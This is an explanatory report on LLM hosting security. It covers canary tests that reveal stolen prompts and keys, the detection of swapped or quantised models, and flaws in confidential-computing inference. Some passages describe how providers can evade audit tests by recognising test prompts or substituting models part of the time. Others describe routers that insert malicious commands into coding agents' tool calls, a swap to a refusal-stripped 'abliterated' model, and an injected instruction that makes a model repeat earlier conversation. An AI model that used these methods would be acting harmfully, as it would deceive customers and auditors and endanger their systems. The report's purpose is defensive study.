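Moore inferred that the attacker was copying requests at the provider's gateway because some of the stolen keys came from rejected requests. A gateway might reject a request before any model runs because it is malformed or exceeds a limit. An intruder at the gateway would see these requests along with all the others, but one inside the inference engine normally would not.

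The unbroken runs of thefts fit this explanation. If the provider spread requests at random over just two engine servers and the intruder could read only one, the chance of catching 200 requests out of 200 would be 1 in 2²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. It is much more likely that the intruder was reading requests at a component that handles all of them. Moore's team may have worked out the periods afterwards from the thefts, which would weaken this calculation. The calculation would also fail if the provider kept each customer on one server, but even then the provider wouldn't normally pass rejected requests to that server's engine.

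A leak at the aggregator could also have exposed rejected requests, but it should then have exposed keys sent to other hosts too. The reported thefts in these periods involved only one provider.

An error log is harder to rule out. Some gateways save failed requests in full so that engineers can diagnose them, and an intruder who could read a log of all requests would also get the rejected ones. Thieves tested some keys within hours, which fits either live copying or a recent log. The evidence for where the copying happened is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for how it was done is weaker.

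Whether zero data retention (ZDR) could have prevented the theft depends on how the attacker got the requests. KBY Technologies argues that the attacker probably intercepted them before the retention settings applied, in which case no setting could have protected them. If the attacker was reading a log instead, a ZDR setting that also covered rejected requests might have prevented the theft. A provider investigating a similar case should check its error logs as well as its gateway and load balancer, the component that spreads traffic over servers.

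### Resellers who switched on logging

The study also found that resellers can take information from prompts without a break-in. One inference marketplace sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price. Some resellers turned on ordinary request logging, kept the prompts and tried to use what they found in them. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France, using a Mac, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to Dragos's test servers, typing each attempt by hand.

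Dragos hasn't named the marketplace, and anoni.net points out that Dragos doesn't link it to OpenRouter. The researchers found a router that was sending some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator later told Dragos that this had stopped.

Choosing the lowest price can favour the sellers that customers should most want to avoid. Suppose honest resellers buy access at $1.00 per million tokens and charge $1.05. A reseller who expects to make 20 cents from the prompts in those million tokens can charge 90 cents, win the traffic and still make a 10-cent profit. The transfer stations that resell stolen access can charge even less. Some honest companies also charge less because their hardware is cheaper, and a router that selects only on price can't distinguish them from dishonest resellers.

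### The links that MiniMax opened

The third finding concerned a Chinese laboratory that Dragos didn't name in its November post. Moore later identified it to Reuters as MiniMax. Between July and October, MiniMax's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models. For prompts marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds, so the flags didn't prevent this. A flag can change the route a request takes, which could account for the higher share, so the flags probably didn't attract extra attention.

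*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that the links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the model had answered. Moore told Reuters that the visits repeatedly came from an internet connection in Singapore, and that they happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud. When other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines, nobody opened the links. This comparison is some of the study's best evidence because it separates the company running the model from the model itself.

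MiniMax published an explanation on 24 November. It said its security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. MiniMax said it had since turned this off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed, and had deleted the stored links. It also said that it didn't keep full conversations, and that it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Atlas Cloud said the explanation matched its own findings.

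The explanation is plausible for the automatic visits, because security tools often open links to look for malicious sites. But it doesn't fit what a customer would expect from ZDR, because if a system opens a link after 40 hours, somebody has stored that link for 40 hours. Even storing only the link can do harm, because many private documents are open to anyone who has the address.

The Feishu incident needs a different explanation. Twenty-four days after one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have found the rest in stored data. KBY Technologies takes this as evidence of a stored copy of the full prompt. But MiniMax's security logs held links, so the person could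 have found the link there without seeing the prompt. Perhaps MiniMax's staff looked up the eight characters while investigating Dragos's complaint. MiniMax's notice doesn't mention the incident.

The notice also leaves out some later activity. After the automatic visits seemed to stop on 22 October, the researchers saw attempts to download private code repositories that their MiniMax requests had mentioned. They don't know who made the attempts or whether any succeeded. They also detected unusual activity from the Moscow region involving the links, but couldn't establish that anyone had opened them from Russia.

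Chinese law may not protect foreign customers much. China's rules on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully sharing users' inputs with others, but they cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they probably don't protect a customer who reached MiniMax through a US reseller.

### What a canary can prove

The study's observations vary in strength as evidence.

| Observation | What it shows | What else to consider |
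|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses a planted key to add a user to the account | An attacker has the key | Whether the tester's own list of canaries leaked |
| Somebody types a planted password by hand | A person has read the password | The same |
| A system fetches an image link during the request | The request, or at least the link, reached that system | Ordinary image handling |
| A system opens a link days later | Somebody stored the link | An automatic security scan |
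| Nothing happens | Very little | A thief who reads prompts without using what is in them |

A leak of Dragos's own list seems unlikely to explain the main results, because it should have exposed canaries from many unrelated providers, whereas the thefts and visits followed particular hosts. The findings about large US providers call for similar caution to those about MiniMax, since the study also recorded some of them returning to open links after a request. Those visits could be scanning too, but they show that late visits aren't limited to Chinese companies.

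The chance of a false all-clear is easy to estimate. If a thief copies a fraction r of requests and uses a fraction u of the secrets in them, the chance that n canaries all stay silent is

(1 − ru)ⁿ

If the thief copies 1 percent of requests and tries one in ten of the secrets in them, 1,000 canary keys have a 37 percent chance of detecting nothing. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 keys. If the thief wants source code and ignores the keys, no number of canary keys will detect the theft.

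The study also doesn't measure how often hosts leak prompts. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that it doesn't show that all AI providers disclose conversations. The study found three breached providers, but estimating a rate would require a representative sample of the market. Dividing the couple of hundred keys in the largest breach by two million prompts gives about 0.01 percent, but that figure mostly depends on how many prompts the team happened to send to that provider while it was leaking. A customer who sent every prompt there during those periods would have had them all leaked.

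### OpenRouter's response and the missing names

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. That is about 9 percent of the 1,342 active endpoints Walker counted, and a larger share of those that had been eligible. OpenRouter included some endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of violations. To regain eligibility, a provider has to give assurances and pass validation.

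OpenRouter is also adapting Moore's method to run canary tests continuously, and is checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to other companies. 송 reports that OpenRouter had already emailed customers who used MiniMax's models, warning that a third party might have read their prompts and answers and recommending that they replace their keys.

Press accounts conflict over which three providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO names Together AI, Phala and Novita. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* names the same three, relying on a report by the news site BleepingComputer. Miller also names Phala. But Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the providers, and according to anoni.net, OpenRouter still hadn't done so by 1 December.

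OpenRouter's announcement links to statements by Together AI, Phala and Novita, but presents them as security announcements it has received, so a company could appear there without having been removed. The three providers that Dragos found breached are also unnamed, and may not be the three that OpenRouter removed. Novita's statement, for instance, describes a routing error, not a break-in.

Atlas Cloud stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and, according to ENTER.CO, voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter while it finished security tests. It told anyone who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed, search their prompts and answers for keys, passwords and private links, and revoke whatever they found. Customers can act on this advice without knowing who read what, so it is more useful to them than MiniMax's statement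 that it found no disclosure in the requests it checked.

### Which remedies would have helped?

The remedies work against different failures, and none of them covers everything that the study found.

| Remedy | Break-in at the host | Reseller reading its logs | Undisclosed forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned providers | Helps only if the chosen host is secure | Prevents it if none of the chosen hosts is a reseller | Doesn't stop a chosen host from forwarding |
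| Direct contract with a host | Removes the aggregator, but not the risk at the host | Prevents it if the host runs the model itself | Gives the customer a promise to enforce |
| Disclosure of subprocessors | No protection | Lets the customer refuse beforehand | Reveals planned forwarding, but not mistakes |
| Continuous canary tests | Can reveal a theft afterwards | Can reveal it afterwards | Can reveal it if a system opens a link or returns an error |
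| Keeping secrets out of prompts | Protects credentials, but not the rest of the text | The same | The same |

Pinning means choosing the allowed hosts instead of accepting the aggregator's default pool. Pinning a single host makes the service somewhat less reliable, because requests can't go elsewhere when that host runs short of capacity. A short list of checked hosts is probably better, provided that the customer also stops the router from falling back to hosts outside the list.

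Dragos considers using a first-tier provider directly the smallest exposure short of running the model yourself. The customer then has only one company to question and can include terms on data retention, forwarding and breach notification in the contract. But that company can still suffer a breach or share data under its own agreements. Ten separate contracts may also be unrealistic for a small developer who uses models from ten companies.

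A subprocessor is another company to which a provider passes customers' data. Customers of a company like Atlas Cloud would learn from a complete list of subprocessors that their prompts go to MiniMax. Such a list wouldn't have revealed Novita's routing error, because Novita didn't intend to send the requests there. Providers therefore need technical checks like those OpenRouter is developing alongside such lists.

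Canary tests are cheap enough for an aggregator to run all the time. Sending 3,000 canaries to each of 1,342 endpoints would take about four million prompts. At 500 tokens per request, that would be two billion tokens, costing about $280 at the average OpenRouter price that Walker reports. Creating and monitoring the canaries would cost much more. The tests also have to look like ordinary traffic, or a dishonest host could recognise them and handle only those requests properly.

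Customers can plant their own canaries in the material their agents read. For example, a fake key in a code repository would trigger an alert when a thief tried to use it, but the customer would then have to work out whether the key had leaked from a prompt or from the repository itself.

Keeping secrets out of prompts is the only remedy in the table that doesn't depend on knowing the route. Filters can remove credentials in known formats before a request leaves the customer's network, but they miss an ordinary-looking password. Hong Kong's government tells its employees not to enter classified or personal data into outside AI services. Employees can follow that rule when they type a question, but a coding agent may send a password file without anybody deciding to. It is safer to keep credentials where the agent can't read them.

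If nobody else may see the text, the customer has to run the model on its own machines. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams it makes sense only for the most sensitive work. Customers who have sent secrets through third-party hosts since July should replace those secrets, as Network Security Magazine advises. Those who used MiniMax's models on Novita should replace any secrets sent since 28 May.

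## How can a customer know which model produced the answer?

A customer usually can't be sure, from the answers alone, which model produced them. Statistical tests, which often cost less than a dollar, can show that an API behaves differently from a known copy of the model, but not why. A provider that recognises the test can evade it. Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation.

A customer can get the wrong answer for four reasons. An intruder can replace the model, as one did at the host Prime Intellect in November 2026. A provider can save money by serving a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. A configuration error can make the right model work badly. An intermediary can change a good answer on its way back to the customer, which is most dangerous when the answer contains a command that an agent will run.

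### The swap at Prime Intellect

According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced a deployment behind that endpoint at 01:24 UTC on 8 November. The replacement answered requests for a little over 53 hours, until 06:35 on 10 November. It was a publicly available "abliterated" copy of the same model, meaning somebody had modified the weights to remove refusals. The intruder didn't change the chat template, the tokenizer or the serving configuration.

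The company later tested the modified weights. Scores were unaffected on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests how well agents use tools. The results on three collections of harmful requests were very different:

| Test | Refusals by the original model | Refusals by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
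| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

Prime Intellect contacted the affected customers and advised them to review their outputs from that period if they relied on the model's refusals. For example, a company that used the model in a homework app for teenagers would have lost a safeguard without seeing any error.

Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded prompts or answers, took keys or reached other clusters. The endpoint doesn't log requests, but investigators recovered every version of a proxy that the intruder had used, and examined the disks and memory of every machine involved. This gave the company better evidence than NEAR AI had after its own break-in the same week, though the investigation was still open when Prime Intellect published its notice on 19 November. The company hasn't explained how the intruder got in, how staff noticed the swap or what the intruder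 wanted. The intruder may have wanted to use somebody else's GPUs for free to run a model that doesn't refuse requests.

Ordinary quality monitoring would have missed this swap. Operators watch speed, error rates and perhaps scores on capability benchmarks, and an edited copy of the same size should match the original on all of them. Customers wouldn't have noticed much either. If the original refuses one in 10,000 of a customer's normal requests, the only visible change is that the edited copy answers that one.

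A test aimed at refusals would have caught the substitution easily. If the models behave as they did in Prime Intellect's tests, the original refuses at least three of any five JailbreakBench prompts, and the replacement refuses at most one. But the test has to reach the replaced deployment. If that deployment handled a quarter of the endpoint's traffic and the gateway routed each request at random, all five prompts would miss it 24 percent of the time. An operator can avoid this by testing each deployment separately, but a customer can only repeat the test.

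### Testing an API by sampling

A provider can cut costs by serving a smaller model than the one it advertises, or by quantising the advertised model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights need. Some hosts disclose that they quantise, and many customers wouldn't mind.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the customer's suspicion into a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, because a language model's answers vary. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution:

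P(answer | prompt) = Q(answer | prompt)

where P is the trusted copy and Q is the API. To compare them, the test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

distance = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

If two answers from the same source agree at six positions on average, and two answers from different sources agree at five, the distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2. If the API runs the same model in the same way, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and count how often these groups differ as much as the real ones.

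The simulated audits used 25 short Wikipedia passages as prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or about 250 answers from the API. The test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantised and watermarked models, so it detected the typical change about three times in four. It was also good at detecting fine-tuning, but weak at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a difference that few customers would care about. It detected every swap to a wholly different model except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 percent.

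The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than $1, even on the most expensive endpoint. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But Perplexity may not have swapped the model, since its answers were less varied than they should have been, which a lower temperature (the setting that controls randomness) could also cause. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, though the researchers didn't share the work with any audited provider before publishing it. The results are too old to show much about these companies now.

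### How a provider could evade the test

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried these tests and several others against a provider that actively cheats. They considered four tactics: quantising the model, replacing it for only some requests, recognising test prompts and sending them to the genuine model, and withholding data that would help an auditor.

Quantisation alone was enough to evade the simpler methods. Classifiers trained to tell quantised models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely changed, and a quantised Llama-3 70B scored higher than the original on GPQA Diamond, 33.2 percent against 29.6. Asking the model its name doesn't help either, because models rarely report their own size correctly and a hidden instruction can make them give another name. Cai and colleagues also found that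 Gao's test had little power against quantised versions of smaller models. Its power was often close to the 5 percent expected by chance, far below the 2024 median, so an auditor should first check that the test works for the particular model.

Random substitution makes detection harder for a simple mathematical reason. If a provider uses the substitute for a fraction ρ of requests, then

measured distance = ρ² × distance between the two models

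At 20 percent substitution, the distance falls to 4 percent of its full value, and Cai and colleagues found that their test did no better than chance. An auditor can make up for this by collecting about 1/ρ² times as many answers, where ρ is the fraction of requests substituted, because random error in the distance shrinks in proportion to the number of samples. For ρ = 0.2, that is 25 times as many, or about 6,250 answers, which would have cost less than $25 at the prices in the 2024 audit. The provider also gives up most of its savings by using the genuine model for 80 percent of requests.

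More samples don't help if the provider recognises the prompts. Public benchmarks are easy to recognise, so an auditor should use prompts that resemble the customer's normal work and spread them out over time. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for substitution in the reasoning summaries that a service already shows its users, so the auditor doesn't need special prompts.

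A test that compares an API with one reference setup will wrongly flag some honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own temperature, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them, so their outputs can differ from the reference even when they serve exactly the right weights. In the paper's method, the auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely that model was to produce each returned text. The auditor needs nothing from the provider except the text, but the method works only for models with open weights.

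*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how well a cheap audit distinguishes a substituted model from the same model running with different settings. The audit flagged 78 percent of real substitutions and only 8 percent of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61 percent of changes in reasoning effort. A customer might well object if a provider quietly reduced reasoning effort, but would be wrong to accuse it of swapping the model.

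### Resold models that don't match their names

The clearest 2026 evidence of mislabelled models comes from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to closed models through their own credentials without disclosing where requests go. They found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

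The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services. They used LLMmap, a program that sends chosen questions and matches the answers to a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model, and another three matched the right one poorly. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

To measure LLMmap's error rate, the team ran it on test endpoints they had built, some serving the advertised model and others a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of the endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. At a 3 percent false-positive rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should be flagged by mistake, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real. But some don't look like fraud. One service seemed to serve GPT-4o to customers who had asked for the cheaper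 GPT-4o-mini, and another seemed to serve GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller who wanted to cheat would do the reverse, so these could be fingerprinting errors or careless routing.

Benchmark scores were an unreliable guide to which endpoints were genuine. One service apparently replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, which was expected to lower the GPQA score by less than two points, although Qwen was much worse at competition mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent on medical questions through Google's API and about 37 percent through all three resellers, yet LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The resellers' answers matched Google's at almost exactly the same rate, just under 50 percent. The resellers may have shared a supplier or a bad setting, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

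Whether the model was fake or badly configured hardly matters to a customer with medical questions, but it matters more to researchers who publish safety results. The resellers' Gemini gave less harmful answers to attacks than Google's did, so a study that used the resellers' version would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

These results shouldn't be applied to ordinary hosts or to aggregators such as OpenRouter, which the study deliberately excluded because they disclose their routes.

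### Degraded answers without an attacker

A developer that serves its own model can also return bad answers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September of that year. From 5 August, the company misrouted about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine load balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and the bug affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

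About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some were affected much more than others, because the router tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third bug, which came from a compiler, could make the software drop the most likely next token.

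Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups all missed the problem, partly because rare failures barely change a benchmark score. If 0.8 percent of requests fail completely, the score falls by at most 0.8 points, but on a 1,000-question test with a true score of 80 percent, it varies by about 1.3 points from chance alone. Claude also often recovered from single mistakes, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on its production systems.

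In a smaller case in April 2026, InfoQ (2026) reports, Anthropic added a short instruction telling Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer and its text between tool calls to 25. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but broader tests later measured a 3 percent drop in quality, and the company withdrew the change after four days. Checking the weights would not have revealed the problem, because they hadn't changed.

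### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

The developer of an open-weight model has a good reason to check how others run it, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from its own API. The test in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* looks at tool calls, which agents depend on. It counts how often the host's model and the official one both decide to call a tool (TP), how often only the host's does (FP) and how often only the official one does (FN), and combines them as

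F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Even a perfect host would score below 100 percent, because the model's decisions are partly random. When Moonshot compared its own API with itself, Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 76 percent, so the company set the pass mark at 73. Most hosts passed in November 2025, but Novita scored 72.2 and Chutes 68.1. On an older version of K2, with a pass mark of 80, Nebius scored 50.6.

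The verifier also checks whether each tool call has the required format. On the older model, Together AI, Baseten and two other hosts formatted calls correctly only about 72 percent of the time. The open-source engines that Moonshot tested did little better, at 76 percent for vLLM and 73 percent for SGLang. That suggests these hosts were serving the right model with software that didn't enforce the format, rather than cheating. Moonshot advised making the engine enforce it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* also recommends copies of K2 with updated chat templates.

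Moonshot released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong temperature and sampling settings caused many of the odd scores users had reported. The new version checks those settings first, then tests images, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers, which can expose cache bugs and quantisation damage that short tests miss. None of the tests measures refusals. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is reasonable for a new deployment but too slow to catch a two-day swap unless a host runs it constantly.

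Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own API as the standard for a correct answer. Publishing the method reduces concern about this conflict of interest because hosts can repeat the tests. But Moonshot has also published half of the tool-call requests, so a dishonest host could recognise them.

### Intermediaries that change the answer

Even if the host runs the right model correctly, a router between the host and the customer can change the response. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the router decrypts the traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that an agent can't tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. If the response is a tool call for a coding agent, the altered command runs with the developer's permissions and could install a different software package from the one the model chose.

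*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and eight of 400 free ones from public communities inserted malicious code into responses, about 2 percent of the routers tested. Two routers used triggers to avoid detection, so they could have appeared harmless in a short test. The researchers also planted Amazon credentials, which 17 routers used, and a cryptocurrency wallet, from which one router took funds. These were mostly obscure services, so the rates are weak evidence about large aggregators.

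A user who reads each command before it runs might notice a strange one, but many users no longer do. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured decoys and saw 401 coding sessions already running in a mode that doesn't ask for approval. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) adds that an intermediary can rewrite a safe response after the model produces it, so the model's safety training can't prevent the harm.

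The most useful protection customers can add on their own side is probably a gate that blocks every command not on an approved list, since it works wherever a bad command came from. Liu and colleagues also tested software that looks for unusual responses. Crosley reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that it flagged 89 percent of plain insertions but only about half of those designed to evade it. A tamper-resistant log of responses can help an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't stop the command.

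The better fix is for the provider to sign each response with a private key, so that the customer can detect any change. Crosley notes that the study found no major provider doing this. Routers would have to pass on the signed original along with any version they had translated into another format. The signature should also cover the request, because otherwise a router could attach a genuine answer to the wrong question.

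### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling test | The API's answers probably differ from the reference model's | Why they differ, or that a passing API is honest all the time |
| Reference outputs | With token probabilities, that even a compressed copy differs | Much from the text alone, since honest hosts' answers differ too |
| Signed deployment | Somebody with the release key approved this model and its settings | That the key was safe, or that nobody changed the server afterwards |
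| Weight hash | A file is identical to the published one | That the server is using that file, with the right settings |
| Attestation | Which code is running on protected hardware, and which weights if the measurement includes them | That the code has no flaws |
| Signed response | Nobody altered the answer after the provider signed it | Which model produced it |

A customer can compare a provider's answers with reference outputs from a known copy of the model, but these may differ even when the models are the same and randomness is turned off. Cai and colleagues compared local copies of two models with commercial APIs on 100 prompts, and the outputs never matched exactly. Small differences in hardware, software and batching can change one token, and then everything after it. The probabilities that the model assigns to each token are much more informative, but many providers don't supply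 them, and a customer has nothing to compare them with if the weights are secret.

A weight hash would distinguish Prime Intellect's original model from the edited copy, because changing even one weight changes the hash. But the intruder was running a proxy, and if the proxy sent requests to a second model, the original file could have stayed intact on disk. The check therefore has to cover the model that is answering. Requiring a signature before any model can start would also help, unless the intruder controls the software that checks signatures. A valid signature is also not enough if an attacker can get into the signing system, as happened to LiteLLM in October.

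Attestation is the only method in the table that could give a customer direct evidence of what is running without relying on the operator's word. Cai and colleagues note that it needs serving software that the public can inspect and a trusted way to publish the weights' hashes. The right weights can still give poor answers with a bad template or temperature, so the measurement has to include those settings.

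None of these methods shows every company that read the prompt, so a customer worried about errors like Novita's misrouting has to check the route separately.

For most customers, the practical choice is a small private test set drawn from their own work, with some requests that the model should refuse and some that need tool calls. They can run it every day and compare the results with the same endpoint's results from the previous week, even if the model is closed. They can't tell from a sudden change alone whether the cause is an intruder, a cheaper model or a bug, but they have a reason to switch hosts while they ask the provider what changed.

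## How much does confidential computing protect?

Confidential computing can keep prompts from a provider's staff and from intruders on most of its machines. But it works only if requests go through the protected hardware and the code running there has no serious flaw. At Phala, which sells only private inference, an intruder got into a server running in a mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, code inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) had a serious flaw.

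### How private inference works

TLS protects a prompt only as far as the provider's entrance. Private inference keeps it encrypted until it reaches a TEE, usually a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, AMD calls its version SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that works with both. In the general design that Miller describes, a request goes through these steps:

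1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and settings that it loads. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE, and anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the TEE can read.
3. The customer's software, called the client, sends a random number and asks for an attestation.
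4. The hardware signs one. The client checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker and that the measurement matches one published for source code that outsiders can read.
5. The client encrypts the prompt to the TEE's public key and adds a public key of its own for the reply. A gateway can pass this on without being able to read the prompt.
6. A proxy inside the TEE decrypts the prompt and hands it to the inference engine. It encrypts the answer to the client's key before sending it back.

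The attestation in step 4 has roughly this form:

attestation = Sign(H(code and settings), K, n)

where K is the TEE's public key and n is the client's random number. Without K, an attacker could show the client a genuine attestation and then supply a different key. Without n, the attacker could replay an old attestation from before the code changed. The GPU needs an attestation too, because the prompt also passes through its memory.

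A client that skips one of these checks can lose most of the protection. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that draws on Miller's audits, tests providers' attestations every day. In May 2026 it reported that NEAR AI's gateway had no list of approved measurements, so it accepted any up-to-date Intel TDX machine, whatever code it ran. Phala's verification program read certificates from Intel and NVIDIA without checking their signatures.

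A stricter client closed the gap at NEAR AI from the customer's side by requiring particular measurements. On 5 May, the same client detected that a Qwen model had answered a request for DeepSeek-V3.1. An outdated model name could explain the mismatch as easily as dishonesty, but few customers of an ordinary host would have noticed it.

### Which attackers it stops

Private inference helps most against the parties that can normally read everything.

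| Attacker | What they can still do if private inference works |
|---|---|
| Operator or insider | Cut off the service, or install different code, which changes the measurement |
| Intruder outside the TEE | Copy encrypted text |
| Aggregator or reseller | Read everything, unless the customer's own software encrypts to the TEE |
| State with a legal order | Demand account records, or order the company to deploy different code |
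| Supply-chain attacker | Read prompts, if the malicious code gets into an approved build |
| Paying tenant | Time a shared cache, because the other tenants are inside the same TEE |
| Network observer | See the size and timing of packets |
| Key thief | Use the victim's account as before |

The provider still knows which account sent a request, from which internet address, and when. It can see how large the request was, and it needs a token count for billing. If a law firm sends 200,000 tokens to a model every night for a week before a merger, the provider can see that pattern without reading the text. The provider can also observe the timing of a streamed answer more accurately than an observer farther along the network.

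The aggregator's row matters most in practice because many customers reach private inference through an aggregator. Even if the host behind OpenRouter uses a TEE, a customer who sends an ordinary request has to rely on OpenRouter to check the attestation.

### What happened at Phala

Before the incident, Phala's *Private Inference* promised that no intermediary on the host would handle unencrypted text. Every answer came with a signed receipt that the customer could check against a fresh attestation. The page named OpenRouter as a customer.

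An attacker compromised a Phala server that was handling OpenRouter's requests for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* dates the compromise to 21 and 22 October, possibly continuing until 8 November, and reports that the attacker took application credentials from the affected virtual machines. The exposure lasted between two and 19 days, so it is safer for customers who used that model through OpenRouter to assume the longer period when they decide which secrets to replace.

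Miller explains that the attacker first breached Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE's protection. A dashboard can't read the memory of a working TEE, so this alone shouldn't have exposed prompts. But the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, meant for testing software without the full set of protections, and Phala was sending real customers' traffic through it. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

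Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier warned Phala about this kind of mistake when he reported production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode. In May, the registry had also found that every model Phala itself ran on RedPill, one of the services the registry tests, started from a development image. That image included a remote login, and a script installed the operator's login key when the machine started. Switching to the production image, which has no remote login, would alone have closed this route.

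The attacker may never have used that login. The attestation correctly disclosed it, because the script was part of the measured settings, but somebody had to read those settings to see the problem. A client that only compared the measurement with Phala's published one would have found a match and accepted a machine that its operator could log in to.

Receipts don't solve this either. A receipt arrives with the answer, so a customer who finds a fault in the receipt has already sent the prompt.

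Phala had also had a breach a few months earlier, on a separate service where customers rent confidential virtual machines to run their own software. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), a bug in an API let an attacker add a malicious script to some of these machines. The script ran at startup and may have read secrets after the TEE had decrypted them. According to a timeline Phala published later, the attacker spent about seven hours building and testing tools on their own rented machines, then made the first confirmed change to a customer's machine at 22:26 on 31 May. A customer noticed something odd more than 16 hours later, at 14:47 the next day, before Phala's own monitoring had caught it. Phala fixed the bug within an hour of starting to respond.

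That attack didn't break any encryption. If the measurement covers the startup script, as it did in the configurations the registry examined, the changed machines should have produced different attestations. But a different measurement protects secrets only if another system checks it and withholds the secrets.

OpenRouter's traffic to Phala stopped after 11 November, according to Miller's figures, eleven days before OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers.

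### The reply key that Venice could replace

Venice, another seller of private inference, passes encrypted prompts to TEEs at NEAR AI and Phala. On 25 November 2026, a researcher known as KTibow reported that Venice could read the conversations anyway.

The problem was that Venice sent the reply key from step 5 in an unencrypted header, using a message format originally designed by NEAR AI. Venice's server rewrote that header on every request, so an insider at Venice or an intruder on its servers could substitute their own key. The TEE would then encrypt the answer to the attacker's key. The attacker could read the answer, encrypt it again to the customer's real key and pass it on. The customer would see a normal answer and a valid attestation.

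KTibow added that Venice or Phala could also recover the customer's side of the conversation by inserting an instruction for the model to repeat what came before. Encryption to a public key keeps a message secret, but it doesn't show who wrote it, so the TEE needs some other way to reject text that the customer didn't send.

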